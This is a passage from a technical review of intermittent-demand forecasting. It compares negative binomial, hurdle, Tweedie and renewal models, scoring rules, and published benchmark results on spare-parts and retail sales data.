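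The forecast for the next period is again negative binomial, but now the discount factor fixes b as well. With δ = 0.9, b is 9 and the variance is only 11 per cent above the mean. The example item would then have an empty week 31 per cent of the time instead of 75. Matching the 75 per cent would take a δ of about 0.09, which gives almost no weight to any week but the latest. Snyder and colleagues' negative binomial avoids this by estimating b separately. Damato and colleagues' package also includes a Bayesian variant that replaces the Poisson with a negative binomial for the same purpose. The original scheme best suits short records of parts that customers buy one at a time.

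### Smoothing the probability of demand

The hurdle shifted Poisson model estimates occurrence and size separately. A period has a demand with probability θ (the "hurdle"), and the size follows a shifted Poisson distribution. Snyder and colleagues use the same smoothing constants for both estimates, while Damato and colleagues use separate ones and update the size only when a demand occurs. Without damping, this second version has the same updates as TSB, and its mean for the next period equals TSB's forecast. It therefore provides a full distribution for TSB, as the modified Croston model does for Croston's method.

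Smoothing θ implies a hazard that falls with every empty period. The table gives the chance of a demand in the next week under each approach for the example item with r = 3, whose true hazard rises. It assumes a record long enough to fit the static and resampling methods almost perfectly. The smoothed probability uses α = 0.1 and was 0.25 before the last demand.

| Empty weeks so far | True hazard | Static | Markov chain | Resampled intervals, as published | Smoothed probability |
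|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.213 |

The smoothed probability is highest when the true probability is lowest. The Markov chain comes closest to the true probabilities overall, with only two parameters. The column for resampled intervals would match the true hazard if the condition on elapsed time were added.

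The comparison would reverse for an item with falling hazards, and many of the Walmart series have them. A smoothed probability also adapts to lasting changes in the demand rate faster than a static renewal model. Forward sampling gives consistent totals here too.

Its weak point is the size distribution, which models each order as one plus a Poisson number. If orders average five units, this gives an order of 15 or more only about once in 13,000 orders. Orders that large relative to the average are usually more common in real data.

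### Tweedie distributions

Continuous distributions can have a long upper tail, but most give no probability to a demand of exactly zero. Two recent models in Damato and colleagues' package start from a normal distribution and replace its negative values with zero. This changes the mean, as Damato and colleagues point out for one of the models. With the example item's weekly mean of 1.25 and standard deviation of 2.17, replacing the negative values raises the mean to 1.63, so the mean forecast and the quantiles no longer belong to the same distribution.

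The Tweedie distribution has a probability of exactly zero built in. It describes the sum of a random number of amounts, where the number is Poisson and each amount follows a gamma distribution. If the number is zero, so is demand. With mean μ, dispersion κ and a power ρ between 1 and 2,

variance of Y = κμ^ρ

P(Y = 0) = exp(−μ^(2−ρ) / (κ(2 − ρ)))

The power ρ controls the tail. If the mean is 1.25 and the probability of zero is 0.75, the standard deviation is 2.6 with ρ = 1.2, 3.3 with ρ = 1.5 and 5.2 with ρ = 1.8. At ρ = 1.5, about one demand in 20 is for 15 units or more.

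Damato, Azzimonti and Corani used the Tweedie distribution in 2025 in a model called TweedieGP, which Damato, Rubattu and colleagues summarize. The distribution's mean depends on a hidden curve over time. The model starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar values, and updates it using the sales record. The forecast averages over the curves that remain plausible, so it allows for uncertainty about the current level, which forward sampling from a single fitted model leaves out.

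Given the curve, demands in different periods are independent, so the time since the last demand matters only as evidence about the level. The model can also calculate the distribution for a period far ahead without simulating the periods before it. For a lead-time total, however, the forecaster should draw one curve for the whole lead time and then draw each period's demand from it. Drawing a separate curve for each period would ignore that a high level this week makes a high level next week more likely, and so would understate the uncertainty in the total.

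TWEES, which Damato and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the Gaussian process with two damped smoothing recursions. One follows the mean and the other the probability of a demand:

μₜ = αyₜ₋₁ + γμ̄ + (1 − α − γ)μₜ₋₁

θₜ = α′xₜ₋₁ + γ′θ̄ + (1 − α′ − γ′)θₜ₋₁

Here yₜ₋₁ is the last period's demand, xₜ₋₁ is 1 if there was any and 0 if not, and μ̄ and θ̄ are averages over the record. The model then chooses the dispersion so that the Tweedie probability of zero equals 1 − θₜ:

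κₜ = μₜ^(2−ρ) / ((2 − ρ) × (−log(1 − θₜ)))

For the example item with ρ = 1.5, this gives κ = 7.8. With α′ = 0.1 and no damping, an order for nine units now raises the chance of a demand in the next week to 32.5 per cent, the same as an order for five would. In preliminary experiments, Damato and colleagues got worse results when a single recursion controlled only the mean.

With separate constants, the model's implied average order size, μₜ/θₜ, can change in empty weeks because μₜ and θₜ fall at different rates. If α is 0.2, α′ is 0.05 and there is no damping, eight empty weeks reduce the implied size from 5 units to 1.3, although there were no orders to learn sizes from. Damping or choosing similar constants limits the fall. The hurdle model of Damato and colleagues avoids this problem by updating its size estimate only when demand occurs.

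TWEES produces longer forecasts by simulating both recursions forward, so its totals and quantiles agree. The forecasts are still not fully consistent, because the positive values are continuous. Rounding a stock level up to a whole unit is harmless, but rounding each simulated demand to the nearest unit may create too many zeros. With a mean of 1.25, a zero probability of 0.75 and ρ = 1.8, about 41 per cent of the positive demands are below half a unit, and rounding them to zero would raise the share of empty weeks from 75 to 85 per cent.

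### Where a renewal model should lose

A renewal model cannot do better than a good static distribution on an item with no pattern in its timing. If the times between demands are geometric and the demand sizes have the same distribution in both models, the two give the same probability to every demand series. For such an item, a flexible hazard adds a parameter to estimate without improving the forecasts. In a short record, the extra parameter can make forecasts worse even if the timing is somewhat regular. Damato and colleagues, following Boylan and Babai, find static distributions particularly effective when histories are short or very sparse.

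Heavy-tailed sizes are a weaker argument against renewal models. TWEES should beat a renewal model with Poisson sizes on an item with occasional huge orders, but because of the size distribution rather than the timing. A renewal model can also use a shifted negative binomial distribution for sizes. With a mean of five and a shape of 1, this distribution gives a 4.4 per cent chance of an order for 15 units or more, close to the Tweedie figure at ρ = 1.5. A forecaster can also combine a rising hazard with sizes resampled from the record, or with a gamma distribution if the item sells by weight.

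## How the forecasts are scored and what the tests found

To choose between models, a forecaster needs a score that compares forecasts with actual demand. For intermittent items, some standard scores favour a forecast of zero in every period. Three studies use better scores to compare probability models on real data, and a fourth compares single-item models with neural networks. Smoothed models with flexible demand distributions did well in most of the tests. The evidence for flexible interdemand times is much weaker, partly because few studies have tested them.

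### Absolute error rewards the median

The absolute error is the distance between the forecast and actual demand. Its average is smallest when the forecast is the median demand, which is zero for any item with demand in fewer than half of all periods. For the example item with random timing, choosing the forecast with the smallest average error would therefore lead the firm to stock nothing. Forecasting zero every week gives a mean absolute error of 1.25 units. Forecasting the correct mean, 1.25 units, gives an error of 1.25 in the three quarters of weeks without demand and 3.75 in the rest, which averages 1.88.

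Türkmen and colleagues tried two scores that other researchers had proposed for intermittent demand, and found that a forecast of zero often scored better than every method they tested. Percentage errors don't work either, because they require dividing by actual demand, which is usually zero.

The squared error rewards the mean instead. It is 4.69 for a forecast of 1.25 and 6.25 for a forecast of zero. To compare items that sell in different quantities, forecasters often use the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which for a test of h periods after T periods of training is

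RMSSE = √( [average of (yₜ − ŷₜ)² over the h test periods] / [average of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² over the training periods] )

The denominator of the RMSSE is the squared error of a naive forecast that repeats the last observation. If demand is independent from period to period, that error is twice the variance of demand. Even a forecaster who knows the true mean then gets an RMSSE of about 0.71 (√½), so values near 0.7 may mean only that there was nothing more to predict.

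### Scores for quantiles and whole distributions

The quantile loss at level q, for a forecast ŷ and actual demand y, is

2q(y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and 2(1 − q)(ŷ − y) if y < ŷ

The true q quantile minimizes the expected quantile loss. Some studies leave out the factor of 2, which does not affect comparisons. With this factor, the loss at q = 0.5 equals the absolute error. At q = 0.9, each unit of shortage counts nine times as much as each unit left over, as in the stock problem that leads to the 90 per cent quantile. For the random item's four-week total, the expected loss at this level is 3.16 for a stock of 5 units, 1.55 for 10 and 2.04 for 15. The loss is lowest at 10 units, the correct quantile. Türkmen and colleagues call the losses at 50 and 90 per cent the P50 and P90 loss.

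The ranked probability score measures the whole distribution. If F(k) is the forecast probability of demand of k or less, the score is

Σ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

where 1[y ≤ k] is 1 if actual demand was k or less and 0 otherwise. For one week of the random item, the true distribution has an expected score of 0.94. A forecast of certain zero has 1.25, because for a single number this score is the same as the absolute error. The zero forecast therefore loses to the true distribution, though it can still beat a bad one.

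When the quantile loss includes the factor of 2, its average over all levels from 0 to 1 equals the ranked probability score. Levels above 95 per cent, which often matter most for stock decisions, make up only a twentieth of that range, so a forecaster who cares about the upper tail should look at high quantiles separately.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed demand. It penalizes overconfidence most severely. A model that assigns zero probability to positive demand scores minus infinity when any demand occurs.

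A score is "proper" if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. The quantile loss, the ranked probability score and the logarithmic score are all proper. But this guarantee applies only to the expected score, and the test period for a spare part may contain one demand or none, so a worse forecast can score better by chance.

### Averaging over many items

A researcher who tests models on thousands of items must combine thousands of scores. They can divide each score by a measure of the item's scale and average the results, or rank the models on each item and average the ranks, which avoids choosing a scale. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) argue for the scaled average in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, because ranks can favour the wrong model when test periods are short.

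Their simulation draws 100,000 test series from a standard normal distribution and compares the true model with one whose standard deviation is too small, at 0.85 instead of 1. The quantile loss at 99 per cent, averaged over all series, correctly favours the true model at every test length. With four observations per series, though, the mean rank, where 1 is best, is 1.91 for the true model and 1.09 for the wrong one. In about 91 per cent of these short series, every value falls below the wrong model's 99 per cent quantile, which has the smaller loss because it is lower and so closer to the data. In the few series with a large value, the lower quantile can have a much larger loss, but ranks ignore the size of the difference. Mean ranks still favour the wrong model with 28 observations per series, but favour the true one with 100.

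Medians and win rates have the same weakness. According to Corani and colleagues, in a 2023 test by Svetunkov and Boylan the negative binomial was among the best models for Walmart sales at the 99 per cent level by mean score, but among the worst by median score.

If a spare part has demand in a tenth of all months, 53 per cent of six-month test periods contain no demand. A zero forecast is perfect in each of those periods, so it would rank first on most items, regardless of its accuracy on the others.

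Corani and colleagues also compared the Poisson and negative binomial distributions on the Walmart, RAF and 24-month car-parts data. At the 97.5 and 99.5 per cent levels, the negative binomial had the better scaled average on all three datasets, for every test length and with three different ways of scaling. The Poisson had the better mean rank in nearly every case. The only exception was the 97.5 per cent level on Walmart sales, where the negative binomial ranked better once the test was long enough. The simulation is stronger evidence because its true distribution is known, whereas Corani and colleagues assume that the negative binomial is correct for the real data.

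Dividing scores by the error of the naive forecast before averaging them can give the most intermittent items too much influence, because that error is small when a record is almost all zeros. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) shows more generally that averages of common scores can lead to odd choices when the scale varies between observations. Corani and colleagues recommend checking a result with at least two scalings.

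### Snyder and colleagues: distributions matter, and so do the test months

Snyder and colleagues fitted their models to 45 months of demand for 1,046 car parts and tested them on the next six. The table shows improvements over a static Poisson distribution, measured as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores. Small values are close to percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Logarithmic score, one month ahead | Ranked probability score, one month ahead | Absolute error, one month ahead | Ranked probability score, six-month total | Absolute error, six-month total |
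|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static negative binomial | 14.5 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Damped negative binomial | 20.5 | 25.7 | 15.9 | 41.6 | 25.3 |
| Smoothed negative binomial | 20.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 | 44.2 | 31.7 |
| Smoothed hurdle shifted Poisson | 17.2 | 22.7 | 15.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 |
| Modified Croston | 15.8 | 18.5 | 8.9 | 28.2 | 17.4 |
| Harvey–Fernandes | 16.0 | 24.9 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 35.7 |
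| All zeros | −∞ | 10.0 | 68.4 | −2.8 | 26.8 |

The negative binomial with a changing mean was best on both distribution scores. Using it for every part worked better than choosing a model for each part by the Akaike criterion, which gained 23.9 on the one-month ranked probability score.

Absolute error for a single month gives a completely different ranking, with the all-zeros forecast far ahead. This is partly because Snyder and colleagues used each model's mean as its point forecast, although the median minimizes expected absolute error. The static models all have the same mean, so this column does not distinguish between them.

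The all-zero forecast also beat the static models on six-month totals (last column), which is more surprising because these parts had demand in about 40 per cent of months. If demand had stayed at its earlier level, forecasting the mean should have produced roughly half the error of forecasting zero, but it produced about 30 per cent more. Demand in the six test months must therefore have been well below the earlier average, perhaps by half.

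All the parts share those six months, so the test covers many parts but only one downturn. The downturn favors models that react to falling demand, which probably explains much of the smoothed models' lead over the static ones. It probably also explains why the modified Croston model, whose forecast does not fall in months without demand, did worse than the smoothed hurdle model. The negative binomial's advantage over the Poisson is more reliable evidence, since it appears among static, damped and smoothed models.

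### Simulated regular demand

Türkmen and colleagues first tested the models on simulated demand, whose timing they could control. In one experiment, each of 100 items had a demand exactly every 20 hours, with Poisson sizes averaging five units. The P90 loss was 0.460 for a static model with geometric times between demands and Poisson sizes, 0.419 for a static model with negative binomial times and sizes, and 0.412 for a neural renewal model.

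The 9 per cent improvement is in the expected direction, but small for an item whose timing is perfectly predictable. Every model had a P50 loss of 0.256, which is close to mean demand per hour and indicates median forecasts of zero. If the 90 per cent quantile forecasts were also zero, the P90 loss would be 1.8 × 0.256 = 0.461, almost the same as the geometric model's. A model that predicted the exact hour of each demand would have a loss of only about 0.04. The negative binomial model achieves so little of this possible improvement because its variance cannot fall below a minimum, which here corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 hours.

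A second experiment used purely random timing, where a flexible hazard should not help. The two static models scored 0.792 and 0.796, but the neural model did better, at 0.752. All 100 series were generated from the same model, so a network trained on all of them could estimate their common demand rate better than a model fitted to one series. Some of the advantage of neural models on real data may also come from sharing information between items. A static renewal model with shared parameters would have tested this, but Türkmen and colleagues did not include one.

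### Flexible times on real data

The real data were the RAF parts, the Walmart sales, two sets of car parts and daily sales from a UK online retailer. Türkmen and colleagues tested on the last six periods, or the last 28 days for Walmart. The table shows the P90 loss of models with Poisson demand sizes, so the two models in each pair differ only in their distribution of interdemand times.

| Data set | Static, geometric times | Static, negative binomial times | Neural, geometric times | Neural, negative binomial times |
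|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, 51 months | 0.638 | 0.553 | 0.447 | 0.458 |
| Car parts, 24 months | 1.527 | 1.521 | 1.649 | 1.649 |
| RAF parts | 2.878 | 3.299 | 2.592 | 2.893 |
| UK online retailer | 3.043 | 3.121 | 2.906 | 2.937 |
| Walmart | 0.730 | 0.786 | 0.674 | 0.666 |

Among the static models, negative binomial times reduced the loss by 13 per cent on the 51-month car parts, made almost no difference on the 24-month ones, and increased it on the other three data sets. Türkmen and colleagues write that flexible times improved the forecasts on the first three data sets, but the P90 loss on the RAF parts rose by 15 per cent. In the neural models, flexible times helped only on the Walmart sales, and only slightly.

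The one clear success may have little to do with regular timing. Snyder and colleagues used the same 51 months of car parts data and the same six test months. If many parts had stopped selling by then, a negative binomial with a falling hazard would forecast lower demand for them and score better. The gain would then come from recognizing parts that were going out of use, which TSB does with one smoothing constant.

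Türkmen and colleagues divide each model's loss by that of the static geometric-Poisson model and average the ratios over the data sets. For models with flexible times, the published averages are 0.966 for P50 loss and 1.053 for P90 loss, and they conclude that flexible times bring no general improvement. These averages seem to include the neural models. Without the neural models, the published losses give ratios of about 1.00 and 1.10, both worse for flexible times.

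Some of these losses may be due to poor fitting rather than to the flexible distributions themselves. When fitted by maximum likelihood, a Poisson and a negative binomial size distribution both have a mean equal to the average observed size, so switching from one to the other in a static model with geometric times should not change the mean forecast. Yet the root mean squared error rose from 2.45 to 3.26 on the Walmart sales and from 7.84 to 8.44 on the 24-month car parts. Türkmen and colleagues fitted their models with a gradient-based search, which probably stopped before reaching the best parameters on these two data sets. If the search failed for sizes, it may have failed for times too.

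On the RAF data, the P90 loss is a weak test of upper-tail forecasts. Demand occurs in only a tenth of months, so zero is at or near the correct 90 per cent quantile for a typical part. The four neural models have P50 losses of 1.277 or 1.278, which suggests that their medians were zero almost everywhere and that mean demand was about 1.28 units a month. Forecasting zero as the 90 per cent quantile of every part would then give a P90 loss of 1.8 × 1.28 = 2.30. No model did that well, and the best, the static model with geometric times and negative binomial sizes, scored 2.354.

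### How much the neural network added

Averaged over the data sets, the neural models had a P50 loss 10 per cent below the baseline and a P90 loss more than 5 per cent below it. Most of this improvement comes from the 51-month car parts. If they are excluded and the remaining data sets are weighted equally, the untuned networks' average P90 loss is only about 1 per cent below the baseline, or 3 per cent if the tuned Walmart networks are counted as a further data set. On the 24-month car parts, the neural models' losses were 15 per cent above the baseline. Only 18 months were available for training on that data set, which Türkmen and colleagues consider barely enough to contain any interesting pattern.

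The result on the 51-month car parts data is hard to explain. The best network had a root mean squared error of 1.06, against 1.36 for TSB, the best point method, which is a 39 per cent reduction in squared error. On the other data sets, the networks never beat the best point method by more than about 2 per cent. A network could learn from thousands of parts that demand tends to decline, but someone should reproduce an effect this large before anyone relies on it.

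The Walmart sales are a fairer test because their records are long enough for tuning. Türkmen and colleagues chose the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings on a separate validation sample. Tuning reduced the networks' P90 loss to between 0.638 and 0.647, compared with 0.661 for the best smoothed model. The best tuned network had a root mean squared error of 2.19, slightly better than TSB's 2.21. Geometric and negative binomial times between demands again gave nearly the same results, so the gain came from the network and from pooling, not from a flexible hazard.

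### Eleven methods on four data sets

In September 2026, Damato and colleagues compared the eleven methods in their software package on the 24-month car parts, the RAF parts, 118 pasta products and 280 Walmart series. They tested each method on two successive periods, so the results depend less on one unusual stretch. The table shows the quantile loss at 97.5 per cent for seven of the methods, divided by the error of the naive forecast.

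| Method | Car parts | Pasta | RAF parts | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand values, equally weighted | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.400 | 0.276 |
| Fitted static distribution | 0.123 | 0.141 | 0.398 | 0.284 |
| Markov chain with resampled sizes | 0.117 | 0.153 | 0.415 | 0.271 |
| Resampled intervals and sizes | 0.138 | 0.147 | 0.492 | 0.235 |
| Hurdle shifted Poisson, smoothed | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.396 | 0.254 |
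| Negative binomial, smoothed | 0.117 | 0.135 | 0.407 | 0.264 |
| TWEES | 0.117 | 0.136 | 0.406 | 0.239 |

TWEES and the smoothed negative binomial had the best results overall. Neither was always the best, but they seldom ranked outside the top five on any score. TWEES was among the top three on every data set for RMSSE and for the 83.5 per cent quantile. It is Damato and colleagues' own model, so a test by another group would be useful.

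Damato and colleagues note that static distributions were hard to beat at central quantiles, but this was true mainly on the two sets of spare parts. On the car parts, the fitted static distribution was best or joint best at 50, 75 and 83.5 per cent. On the Walmart sales, equal weighting of past values had a loss of 0.769 at 75 per cent, compared with 0.651 for both TWEES and the smoothed negative binomial. The Walmart records cover more than five years, so sales had time to change.

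Seven methods tie on the RAF parts at the median, with a loss of 0.316, because they all forecast zero. The loss of a zero forecast at other levels can be calculated from this figure. It would be 0.474 at 75 per cent, the same as the best methods' loss, and about 0.528 at 83.5 per cent, slightly below the best published value of 0.532. Zero is a poor forecast only at 97.5 per cent, where its loss would be 0.616 against 0.396 for the best method. For parts demanded this rarely, tests at lower levels cannot show which method is better for setting stock.

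The RMSSE is no more informative on the RAF parts. Its values range from 0.702 to 0.741, close to the 0.71 that forecasting the true mean would give if demand were independent from month to month. Averaging square roots over short test periods tends to lower the RMSSE slightly, so TWEES's score of 0.702 is not evidence that it found a pattern in the demand.

The smoothed hurdle model was best on the RAF parts at 97.5 per cent but seventh at 99.5 per cent, because its Poisson distribution of order sizes gives too little probability to the largest orders. One of the package's two methods based on a normal distribution tied for second on the RAF parts in RMSSE, but its loss at the median was 0.536, because a normal distribution with a positive mean cannot have a median of zero.

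### One model per item or one for all

In an earlier comparison, from January 2026, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on many items beats models fitted to one item each. They used five data sets and trained every network ten times, because results vary with the random starting values. They divided each quantile loss by the loss of the item's historical quantiles on the training data, so these figures are not comparable with those in the later study.

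TweedieGP was the best single-item model on the Walmart sales. Its scaled loss at the 90 per cent level was 1.25, compared with 1.31 for a later version of Svetunkov and Boylan's multiplicative model and 1.54 for the historical quantiles. On the RAF parts, TweedieGP, the most elaborate of the three, did worst, with a loss of 1.15 compared with 1.08 for the multiplicative model and 1.10 for the historical quantiles.

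The TiDE network beat all the single-item models on the Walmart sales and generally beat them at the 80, 90 and 95 per cent levels on the other data sets. The RAF parts were again the exception, as historical quantiles beat the networks on RMSSE and at the 80 and 90 per cent levels. At 99 per cent, TweedieGP was competitive with the networks. The choice of output distribution mattered most at that level, where replacing TiDE's negative binomial with a Tweedie distribution lowered the scaled loss by 0.13 on the Walmart sales, by 0.23 or 0.24 on the three sets of spare parts and by 0.97 on the online retailer's sales.

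The test behind the last figure is unusual because its days fall in the Christmas season, as the retailer's records end on 9 December. Mean demand over the final six days was about 2.06 units per item, judging by the P50 losses of Türkmen and colleagues, compared with 0.98 over all 90 days. At the 99 per cent level, the single-item models all had losses about seven or eight times those of the historical quantiles in training. None of these models accounted for Christmas, and the test may favour distributions with a long upper tail for that reason alone.

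### Renewal models are largely missing from the recent tests

Neither 2026 comparison includes a parametric renewal model whose hazard changes smoothly with elapsed time, such as one with negative binomial or Weibull interdemand times. The simpler renewal processes included are the static hurdle distribution (a candidate for the fitted static method), the Markov chain and the resampled intervals.

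The resampled intervals gave the most uneven results. They had the lowest loss on the Walmart sales at both 97.5 and 99.5 per cent, but the highest on the RAF parts at 97.5 per cent. One likely cause is that the method has few past demands to draw from. Another is that it leaves out the unfinished interval at the end of each record, which would also help to explain why it had the worst RMSSE on the RAF parts. A parametric model that was also fitted to the unfinished interval would avoid both problems, so the poor results from resampling are not evidence against renewal models in general.

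The 2021 tests, which probably contain fitting errors, are the only remaining evidence on flexible parametric models of the times between demands across whole data sets. Van der Auweraer and colleagues ran stock-control tests in 2026, but on items they had selected because the timing looked regular. Such tests can show whether these models help on suitable items, but not whether a firm should use them for its whole range.

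It is also doubtful whether the usual benchmarks could detect a benefit. If the example item's times follow the negative binomial with r = 3, a forecaster who knows the true hazard has an expected ranked probability score for a single week only 4 per cent lower than one who assumes a constant chance of one in four. The P90 loss is the same for both, because the true chance of a demand is never below 12.5 per cent and so the weekly 90 per cent quantile is always five units under either model.

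The difference is much larger for the four-week total. Just after a demand, the true 95 per cent quantile is 10 units, while a constant-hazard model gives 15. The expected quantile loss is 0.70 for 10 units and 1.10 for 15, so knowing the hazard reduces the loss by 36 per cent. The example exaggerates the effect because every order is exactly five units. But Türkmen and colleagues and both 2026 studies scored single periods. Only Snyder and colleagues scored totals, and their one renewal-type model, the modified Croston model, had a constant hazard between demands.

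Averages over a whole catalogue would dilute even a large benefit. Van der Auweraer and colleagues found significantly regular timing in hardly more RAF parts than chance would produce. If the loss really were 36 per cent lower for one part in twenty and unchanged for the rest, the average would fall by less than 2 per cent, which is about the difference between several of the leading methods on the RAF parts. To detect the benefit, a benchmark would have to report separate results for items with regular timing, identified from the training data alone.
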